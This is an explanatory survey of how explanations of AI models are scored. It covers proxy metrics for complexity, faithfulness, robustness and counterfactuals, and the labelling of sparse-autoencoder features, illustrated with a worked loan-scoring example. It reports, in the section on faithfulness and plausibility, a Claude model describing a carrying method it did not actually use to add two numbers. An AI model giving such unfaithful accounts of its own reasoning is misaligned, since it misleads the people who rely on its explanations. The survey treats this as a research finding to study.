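# Measuring and choosing explanations of AI models: quantitative proxies and human selection

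## Why explanations of AI models are judged by stand-in measures

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that produces explanations of AI models, or of their individual outputs, for people who want to understand them. These people range from engineers who debug a system to people whose loan or diagnosis depends on one. An explanation works if its reader understands the model better afterwards. To find out, a researcher has to recruit people, teach them a task and test them. It is quicker to compute a number from the explanation itself, such as how few features it mentions or how closely it tracks the model, and most researchers report that instead. Such a number is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for how well the explanation serves a person and can be computed without human participants.

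### Forms of explanation

An explanation can cover a whole model, a single prediction, or one component inside a neural network. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use "global" for knowledge of the patterns a model follows in general and "local" for the reasons behind one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application.

Some models are small enough for a person to read whole. A rule such as "approve if income exceeds £40,000 and the applicant has missed no payments" is both a model and its own explanation. For larger models, researchers usually add an explanation after training. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In a positive sentence,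 the word "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02. Attributions for text are often shown as highlighting. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the highlighted words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered them the loan if their income had been £45,000. Data attribution identifies the training examples that most affected an output, such as the record of an earlier borrower who defaulted. Language models can also write explanations in sentences, either by stating a reason or by writing out steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought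 ("6 plus 9 is 15, write 5, carry 1").

Other explanations describe a network's internals. A neural network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a few active features out of many, and the explanation of a feature is often just a label. Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that strengthening that feature made the model talk about the bridge.

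Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later method that replaces the label with free text. This method needs a stand-in measure because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the text against a right answer. One copy of the model explains the activation in text, and Anthropic trains a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and Anthropic trains the first copy to raise this score. Anthropic reports that the texts became more informative as the score improved, but that they sometimes contain invented details.

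### The argument from incomplete specification

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, ad servers, postal sorting machines and aircraft collision avoidance systems compute their outputs without human intervention and need no explanation, either because a bad output has no serious consequences or because people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete.

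Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as they do when estimating a missile's position. A lender who wants a "fair" classifier may have a notion of fairness that is too abstract to encode, and even after the lender has protected every group that came to mind, the data may still hold a bias the lender didn't think of. Safety goals are also incomplete, since nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. So is the objective of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. In all these cases, an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the specification left out.

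This makes explanations hard to score. If the lender could write fairness down as a formula, it would test the model against the formula or train the model to satisfy it, and would have little need to explain the model for that purpose. Explanations are most useful when no such formula exists. But a score for explanations is itself a formula, and it has to stand in for a goal such as helping a person notice what nobody wrote down. Scoring explanations therefore has the same problem as one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples of incompleteness, an algorithm that optimises a proxy for its real goal.

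Scoring explanations without a definition of fairness is difficult but not quite contradictory, because a score only has to rise and fall with people's success at finding problems. A property such as being short enough to read could plausibly help people find many unforeseen problems. But how much it helps depends on what they are looking for, since a short explanation makes the largest factor easier to see and a small factor easier to miss. Every score therefore relies on a guess, usually unstated, about the reader's question.

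The argument also doesn't cover every reason for wanting an explanation. An applicant who is refused a loan would want to know what to change even if the lender had specified its problem perfectly. This goal is fairly definite, so a formula is more likely to capture it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) identifies counterfactual explanations as having a well-specified objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. But *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, and that several diverse counterfactuals may help a person more.

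*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. It also argued that neither algorithms nor experiments can fix a flawed formulation of a problem. That warning applies to user studies as much as to formulas, since researchers running a study must also decide what the explanation is for.

### Three levels of evaluation

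Doshi-Velez and Kim's response is to keep people somewhere in the chain of evidence. They sort evaluations by how much human involvement each has.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by a person helps. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design well.

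Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people, often laypeople, using simplified tasks. A researcher might show participants pairs of explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one.

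Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for interpretability and involves no human participants. For example, a researcher might treat a decision tree with fewer levels as more interpretable and then look for the most accurate tree of a given depth. Once the proxy is defined, researchers have an optimisation problem, which may be hard but is of a kind they know how to approach.

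Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formulas most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the class of models or the penalty in question. On their account, a researcher who shows that a new method gives sparser explanations is assuming that someone else has already shown that sparsity helps. They allow exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They left open the question of which proxies suit which applications, and proposed to study it with a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They conceded that each cell would be expensive to fill. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues are still asking for this kind of validation, and want properties such as sparsity and stability to be treated as hypotheses to test for each task.

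Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and 11% included a user study, which tests explanations on people. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

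Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower share, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). That is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" but did not include the term "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study". They allow for a tenfold error, which would still leave only 7%, and they cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which one in five tested with users. For the main machine learning conferences, between a tenth and a fifth seems more believable. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues, which their count left out.

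A low share does not by itself violate Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, because a paper may rely on validation that someone else did. But that validation has to exist, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports no positive association between standard scores and how clear people found explanations or how confident they felt.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

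Part of the confusion over scores comes from conflating faithfulness, plausibility and understanding, which can vary separately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness, its term for faithfulness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user.

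*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimates the total, at around 92 in TechSpot's account, while another part computes only that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*. That description is plausible but unfaithful. A chart of every unit involved in the sum could be faithful and still baffle nearly any reader. Readers who understand an explanation can use it, for example, to predict where the model will go wrong, but those who believe the carrying story will predict the wrong errors.

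Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot detect the error by inspection. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so people who rate explanations are rating their plausibility. People may also be too easily satisfied. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people accept an empty reason if it is phrased as a reason.

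Measuring users' performance instead of their opinions does not fully solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing true about how the model reached that answer. User tests therefore cannot replace checks of faithfulness, and computed faithfulness scores are properly used for those checks. The further claim that these scores are a proxy for understanding needs evidence from people.

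A faithful explanation can also mislead if the reader generalizes from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured the loan. She might plan to save $5,000 a year, raise her income to $55,000 and reapply at 34. But the explanation applies to her original age and income, and with a complex model it doesn't guarantee approval once those have changed. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar error in their sentiment model. A reader who sees a score of 0.48 for "memorable" might conclude that more positive words score at least as high, but only 3.1% of them do.

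### A loan score with two readers

A much simpler lender will serve as a running example. Its model computes

score = 3.0 × income + 1.0 × savings + 0.4 × postcode.

Each feature is a number in made-up units. The applicant has the value 1 on every feature, so it scores 4.4. The baseline, the reference input from which contributions are measured, has the value 0 on every feature and scores 0. Because the model only adds terms together, resetting one feature to its baseline value lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, and that amount is the feature's contribution.

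| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Savings | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 23% |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 9% |

The model is deliberately simple so that nobody can dispute these contributions. Any disagreement over which explanation is best must therefore come from the readers. The applicant wants to know what matters most, while an auditor must find any use of postcode, perhaps because postcode can be a stand-in for ethnicity. Gilpin and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision and people who audit the system need different explanations.

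For the applicant, "income: 3.0" is a complete answer, but the auditor learns nothing from it about postcode. Adding savings doesn't help the auditor, because "income: 3.0, savings: 1.0" accounts for 4.0 of the 4.4 points but still omits postcode. "Postcode: 0.4" is as short and as true as "income: 3.0", and it would answer the auditor's question but give the applicant a poor idea of what drives the score.

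The auditor also has to choose carefully which applicant's explanation to read. For a different applicant, whose postcode value is 0, postcode contributes 0 × 0.4 = 0 to the score, even though the model still uses postcode. A local explanation of that score could list every feature correctly and not reveal the problem. To rule postcode out, the auditor needs the model's weights, or explanations for applicants whose postcode value differs from the baseline.

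## How explanation quality is turned into a score

The evaluation toolkit Quantus offers more than 30 formulas for scoring explanations, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues collected formulas from the machine learning literature and found that almost all of them measure faithfulness, complexity, robustness or homogeneity. Complexity is how much an explanation contains, and robustness is how little it changes between similar inputs. Homogeneity is whether explanations are equally good, for example equally faithful, for different groups of people. Counterfactual explanations also have their own scores, many of which measure the size of the suggested change.

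### Complexity

Write aᵢ for the number that a feature attribution gives to feature i. The simplest complexity score counts the numbers that aren't zero:

count = number of features with aᵢ ≠ 0

In the loan example, the full attribution (3.0, 1.0, 0.4) has a count of 3 and "income: 3.0" has a count of 1. Counting features assumes that each extra feature takes the reader about the same effort.

A count is awkward to optimise, because a small change to one of the numbers usually leaves it where it was and gives no clue about which way to move. For this reason Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the numbers:

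L1 = |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|

L1 works well as a penalty because reducing it tends to push small numbers all the way to zero. It works less well for comparing finished explanations. "Income: 3.0" has an L1 of 3.0 and "postcode: 0.4" has an L1 of 0.4, although each gives the reader one item to take in. Similarly, (3.0, 1.0, 0.4) has the same L1 as (4.4, 0, 0), which is 4.4, even though the first has three nonzero numbers and the second has one.

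Some scores avoid this by measuring how concentrated an attribution is. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* divides L1 by L2, the square root of the sum of squares. The ratio is 1 when a single feature has all the attribution, 1.73 when three features share it equally, and 1.38 for the lender's attribution. Entropy, another such score, depends only on each feature's share of the total. It is 0 for a single feature, 1.10 for three equal ones, and 0.82 for the lender's attribution.

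A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions. One common score for it is depth, the largest number of questions on any route to an answer. Path length is the number of questions asked about a particular input, and researchers can average it over many inputs. Suppose a tree settles 90% of loan applications with one question and the rest with five. Its depth is 5, but its average path length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Depth and the number of branches would matter more to an auditor who has to read the whole tree than to most applicants, who would see only one question. Sets of if-then rules have similar scores, such as the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule and how often features recur.

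Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but they concede that the formulas measure only its size. So a rule with two unfamiliar medical terms would score as simpler than a rule with three everyday terms.

Effective complexity combines an explanation's size with its accuracy. It is the smallest number of top features needed to keep the model's output within a chosen tolerance of the full score. Keeping only the applicant's income gives 3.0, which is 1.4 short of the full score, and keeping income and savings gives 4.0, which is 0.4 short. Effective complexity is therefore 1 if the tolerance is 1.5 points and 2 if it is 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.1, it is 3, because postcode must also be kept.

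### Faithfulness as a match with the model

The most direct way to score faithfulness is to compare the explanation's numbers with the model's own behaviour. Gradient matching compares them with the gradient, ∇f, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly:

gradient mismatch = Σₙ ‖aₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²

Here aₙ is the explanation of input xₙ, the bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, and lower is better. The lender's gradient is (3.0, 1.0, 0.4) for every applicant, including the one whose postcode value is 0. An explanation that lists the contributions to that applicant's score, (3.0, 1.0, 0), has a mismatch of 0.4² = 0.16. Only an explanation that reports 0.4 for postcode can have a mismatch of zero. Gradient matching therefore suits the auditor, who wants to know whether the model would respond to postcode, better than it suits someone asking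 how the model arrived at this applicant's score.

But the gradient only measures the effect of small changes, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. If the lender stopped counting savings above a cap, the gradient for savings would be zero for anyone over the cap, even if losing all their savings would make the lender reject them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates the same problem with an S-shaped function that has flattened out at the input.

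Function matching treats the explanation as a small linear model and compares its output with the real one:

function mismatch = Σₙ (aₙ · xₙ − f(xₙ))²

The product aₙ · xₙ multiplies each feature's value by its number in the explanation and adds up the results. For the original applicant, whose values are all 1, the explanation (3.0, 1.0, 0.4) gives 4.4, which matches the model's output exactly. So does (0, 0, 4.4), which attributes the whole score to postcode. Because this formula gives each input its own explanation, there is only one output to match, which is not enough to determine three numbers.

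Infidelity, a related score, fixes this by checking whether the explanation also predicts what happens when the input changes by some amount I:

infidelity = average over I of (a · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

If postcode falls by 0.5, the explanation (0, 0, 4.4) predicts a drop of 2.2 points. The real drop is 0.2, so the squared error is 4.0. The researcher chooses which changes to average the error over, and that choice can favour some methods. Subhash and colleagues point out that LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around each input, produces explanations that are optimal on infidelity, so a comparison that LIME wins on this score is partly circular.

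### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion curves test how an explanation ranks the features. The researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. For the lender, removing a feature means resetting it to its baseline of 0.

| Features removed | Order: income, savings, postcode | Order: postcode, savings, income |
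|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| One | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Two | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised area | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The area comes from dividing each output by 4.4 and joining the points with straight lines over a width of 1. For the first order, it is (1.00/2 + 0.32 + 0.09 + 0/2) / 3 = 0.30. Lower is better, so putting income first gives a much better score.

An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds features back, most important first, so a larger area is better. Adding income first gives an area of 0.70. For a model that only adds terms together, the insertion and deletion areas for the same order sum to 1, so the second curve adds no information. When features interact, the sum can differ from 1. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.39 for the lender.

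These areas depend only on the order of the features, so an explanation that scores them 100, 2 and 1 gets the same area as the correct one. The areas also depend very little on features with small effects. Swapping savings and postcode raises the deletion area only from 0.30 to 0.35, so an explanation can misplace the feature the auditor cares about and still score well.

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant called MoRF, for "most relevant first", that averages the drop in output over all the steps. For the lender's correct order, MoRF is 2.85. Removing the least relevant features first gives an average drop of 1.55. The difference, 1.30, is a score called the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC).

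Two further scores apply to a selected set of features instead of a ranking. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the selected features are kept, so a smaller value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, so a larger value is better. For the lender, the two scores always rank sets in the same order, because removing a set lowers the output by exactly the amount that set contributes when present.

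They can disagree about a slightly different lender, which uses the larger of income and savings:

score = 3.0 × max(income, savings) + 0.4 × postcode

An applicant with the value 1 on everything scores 3.4. If an explanation selects income alone, the output with only income is 3.0, so sufficiency is 0.4 (lower is better). Removing income changes nothing, because savings takes over, so comprehensiveness is 0 (higher is better). If the explanation selects postcode alone, sufficiency is 3.0 and comprehensiveness is 0.4. Income is therefore the better explanation on sufficiency, but postcode is better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

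### What replaces a missing feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a researcher who removes income has to replace it with another value. The loan example used 0. Suppose the auditor instead uses the values of the average applicant, who has an income of 1 and the value 0 for savings and postcode. Removing income now changes nothing, because this applicant's income is already average. Removing income, then savings, then postcode gives scores of 4.4, 4.4, 3.4 and 3.0. The reverse order gives 4.4, 4.0, 3.0 and 3.0. If 4.4 counts as 1 and 3.0 as 0, the areas are 0.60 and 0.40, so the reverse order now ranks as better, although it ranked as worse when removed features were set to 0.

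Both results are valid. The test measures what separates the applicant from someone who has nothing when the baseline is 0, and from a typical applicant when the baseline is the average.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares several ways to represent an absent feature when computing Shapley values, a form of attribution that averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. Deletion tests can use the same options.

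| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| One fixed value, such as zero or the mean | The result depends heavily on the value |
| Random values from the whole possible range | Ignores which values are common |
| Values from other people in the data | Can create combinations that never occur |
| Values typical of people who share the remaining features | Hard to estimate when there are many features |

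The last option avoids strange combinations, but it can give postcode credit even when the model never uses it, which would badly mislead the auditor. This can happen if postcode and income are correlated, because a known postcode then helps to fill in a missing income.

In the same comparison, Shapley values averaged 0.11 with zero as the fixed value and 0.19 with the mean, on a deletion score where lower is better. The margins on those figures, 0.08 and 0.13, are at least as large as the difference between the two averages. The score tracked how uncertain the model became, whereas most deletion tests track the model's output.

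Strange inputs cause a different problem. A neural network learns from ordinary data, so its output for a photograph full of blanked-out pixels may have little to do with how it treats intact photographs. The output could fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the picture no longer resembles the data the network learned from. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the second effect is large. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, removing pixels in random order produced an average drop of 0.599, close to the 0.628 produced by removing them in the order given by GradCAM, an established attribution method. ABPC largely cancels this effect by subtracting the result for one removal order from the result for another. On ABPC, the random order scored 0.008 and GradCAM scored 0.424.

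ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a more thorough remedy. The researcher removes the feature from the training data as well and trains a new model. Because the new model has been trained on such inputs, any loss of performance should reflect missing information. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) defines a feature's contribution under ROAR as the difference between the outputs of the original model and the model trained without that feature.

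ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one the auditor is investigating. Suppose that in the lender's data everyone's postcode value equals their savings value. A model trained without postcode can raise the weight on savings from 1.0 to 1.4 and reproduce every score. ROAR would then put postcode's contribution at 0, although the lender's actual model adds 0.4 for it. ROAR measures whether a feature holds information that the other features lack, which helps in deciding what data to collect but doesn't show whether the deployed model uses postcode. It also requires a new round of training for every set of features. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness scores because it changes the model instead of only the input.

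### Robustness

People tend to apply an explanation to cases that look similar, as the applicant did who planned to reapply two years later. Robustness scores measure how safe that is, by comparing explanations of neighbouring inputs. Tadesse and colleagues give an average and a maximum version, both of which are better when lower:

average difference = Σₙ Σₘ s(xₙ, xₘ) × ‖aₙ − aₘ‖²

maximum difference = Σₙ maxₘ ‖aₙ − aₘ‖²

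The factor s(xₙ, xₘ) is larger for more similar inputs, and the maximum runs over the neighbours of each input. Suppose an input has ten equally similar neighbours. Nine have the same explanation as the input, and the tenth has an explanation at a squared distance of 4 from the input's. The average for that input is 0.4 and the maximum is 4. The average describes the typical reader's experience and is easy to estimate from a random sample. The maximum is the better guide if someone might deliberately look for the tenth neighbour, for example by changing a medical image slightly to move the highlighting away from a tumour.

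The maximum version counts a change in the explanation the same however close the neighbour is. Another common score, local stability, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a change of 0.5 in the explanation between two inputs 0.01 apart counts as 50.

An explanation that never changes is perfectly robust on all of these scores, whether or not it is true. Sometimes the model's output changes abruptly, for instance at an income threshold, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* allows for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. The score also depends on whether the explanation reports weights or contributions. The lender's weights are the same for everyone and therefore perfectly robust, but if income rises from 1 to 1.1, its contribution rises from 3.0 to 3.3.

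Subhash and colleagues also describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues in which the explanation should change. The test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If they look alike, the explanation cannot depend much on what the model learned.

Homogeneity scores apply a similar comparison to groups. If the faithfulness error is 0.1 for nine tenths of applicants and 1.0 for the rest, the average error is 0.19, which looks low, but the largest gap between a group and that average is 0.81.

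### Scores for counterfactual explanations

Scores for counterfactual explanations mostly compare the changed input, x′, with the original input, x. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, define the three most common ones as follows:

sparsity = number of features where x and x′ differ

proximity = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

closeness = average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the training data

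Lower scores are better on all three measures, so a low "closeness" score confusingly means that the counterfactual is close to the data. Suppose the lender approves loans at 5.0 and the applicant has 4.4, so the applicant needs another 0.6.

| Change | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Income +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Savings +0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Postcode +1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Income +0.1 and savings +0.3 | 2 | 0.4 |

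The first three options score the same on sparsity, which, like counting features, is based on the assumption that fewer changes are easier to follow. The rise in income scores best on proximity, which is based on the assumption that small changes are easy to make. But that result depends on the units. If the lender recorded savings in units ten times as large, the required change in savings would be 0.06, and the savings option would score best instead. Researchers usually avoid this by putting features on a common scale, as Liedeker and colleagues did, but a common scale doesn't show whether the applicant would find it easier to earn more or to save more.

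Closeness is meant to rule out suggestions that match no real person, such as a large income with no employment. It assumes that a combination of values common in the data is also realistic for this applicant, but the applicant may be unable to move house, however many people live in the suggested postcode.

Liedeker and colleagues also compute four less common scores. Diversity measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another. The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models assign to the desired outcome. The trust score measures whether x′ is closer to training examples with that outcome than to training examples with other outcomes. Completeness takes the most important features and measures what share of their total importance belongs to those the counterfactual changes. The importances come from SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values,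 so completeness also has the missing-feature problem.

### How far scores with the same name disagree

Subhash and colleagues set out to clear up confusion over terms such as "completeness", which has several meanings. Liedeker and colleagues use it for a property of counterfactuals. In some papers on feature attribution, it means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. In another paper in the survey, it measures how well a set of concepts predicts the right answer. Papers also use different names for the same property, so "robustness" in one is "stability" or even "fidelity" in another. The survey itself is inconsistent, linking necessity with false positives in one subsection and with false negatives in the next.

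Using the name "faithfulness" for several formulas is a problem because they can give different results. Li and colleagues applied five faithfulness scores to several attribution methods on image and text models. Three of the scores were MoRF, ABPC and infidelity. The fourth compared each explanation with the average explanation from many models, and the fifth used images with planted patches that the model had to rely on. The strongest correlation between any two scores was only about 0.6 in absolute value, where 1 would be perfect agreement. MoRF and ABPC correlated at 0.29, even though ABPC is calculated from MoRF and one other quantity. MoRF was uncorrelated with the score based on the average explanation.

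The choice of score therefore changes which method wins. For ResNet-50, each of these three scores has a different winner:

| Attribution method | MoRF (higher is better) | ABPC (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | **0.424** | 2.496 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.709** | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | **2.323** |

More recent comparisons find some pattern in the disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports strong agreement among five faithfulness scores, including ABPC, sufficiency and AOPC (another name for MoRF's average drop). Infidelity and monotonicity were each unrelated to the other faithfulness scores. Among the complexity scores, effective complexity was almost unrelated to entropy and sparsity, which is less surprising because effective complexity also depends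 on the model's output.

The strong link between AOPC and ABPC conflicts with the correlation of 0.29 that Li and colleagues found. The two benchmarks used different models, data and kinds of correlation, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. Agreement between two scores in one setting is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in another.

Pooling results from many models can also hide agreement between scores. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that its new score had a correlation of 0.12 with infidelity, an established score, across all datasets and models together, but 0.43 within a single dataset, model and data split. The second figure matters more to someone choosing an explanation method for one model. Li and colleagues and *DocXEval* both pooled their results, so their correlations may understate how well the scores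 agree when someone is making that choice.

One interpretation of the remaining disagreement is that faithfulness is a single property that the scores measure badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes roughly this view, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked best by one score was often ranked worst by another. It recommends reporting several scores and where they disagree. *DocXEval* offers some support, because the two scores that agreed with none of the others also did not reliably distinguish between the explanation methods, as one would expect from noisy measurements.

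Shanklin and colleagues argue for the other reading. They say that "accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, which changed inputs bear on that claim or how to combine the results, so two scores can settle these points differently and both be sound. The loan example supports this reading, because changing the baseline reversed the ranking even though nobody disputes how the lender's model works and the arithmetic has no noise.

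Better measurement alone may not settle which attribution method is best. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests methods on small handmade networks whose correct attributions are known in advance, which can expose a method that is plainly wrong. But whoever built the networks had to decide what "correct" meant, and *XAI-Units* doesn't claim to produce a definitive ranking. Reporting several scores is more honest than reporting one, but it leaves the choice of method to the reader.

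Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing a score based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the refusal. Because the list is short, the score should evaluate a selected set of features. The lender must still decide whether the reasons should distinguish the applicant from someone with nothing, the average applicant, or someone who narrowly got the loan.

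## Scoring explanations of a neural network's internal features

The activations inside a language model don't come with names, unlike the inputs that feature attributions score, such as income or postcode. Each number in an activation comes from one neuron, which usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mix of neurons) and using only a few directions at a time. To explain the network, researchers have to find these directions and then describe them, and they rely on proxies for both.

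### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation, x, as a longer list of feature values, h, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. ReLU turns negative values into zero, which lets most features stay off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic training objective as

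loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm of the feature values, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes active features. Researchers usually report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at once.

This formula doesn't measure whether people can understand a feature. Researchers use it because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to train against, and because SAEs trained this way produce many features that people recognise. But a better value doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It could do this by keeping a separate feature for every activation, but those features would be no easier to understand than the activations themselves.

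A less extreme problem, feature absorption, occurs in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a network represents "mammal" and "pig" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and adds them together when a text is about a pig. An SAE could represent that text in two ways:

| Features the SAE has learned | Values on the pig text | L1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" and "pig" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
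| "Mammal except pig" and "pig, including mammal" | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The 1.41 is √2, the length of the sum of the two directions. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower loss, so training favours it. The SAE then has a feature that fires on every mammal except pigs. Anyone who looks at the texts that activate it will probably label it "mammals" and be wrong about pigs.

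### From activating texts to a scored label

SAEs can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The procedure in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is typical:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to write a short label for what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
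3. Build a test set of 50 passages that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random passages that don't.
4. Give a separate GPT-4o-mini judge the label and ask it which passages activate the feature. The share it gets right is the label's score.

This is forward simulation, except that the judge is a language model instead of a person and predicts a single feature instead of the whole model's output. The test passages should be different from the ones used to write the label. Otherwise, a label that fits only the original passages would score well.

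Researchers vary what the judge has to do. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Test | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | How strongly each token activates the feature |
| Detection | The label and a passage | Whether the passage activates the feature at all |
| Fuzzing | The label and a passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label |
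| Intruder test | Five passages and no label | Which passage doesn't activate the feature |

Simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, is the most demanding method and is also expensive. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI cut the cost about 150-fold by switching to detection and to open-source models. The extra detail in simulation may add little. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found rank correlations with human scores of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

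### How the strongest activations mislead

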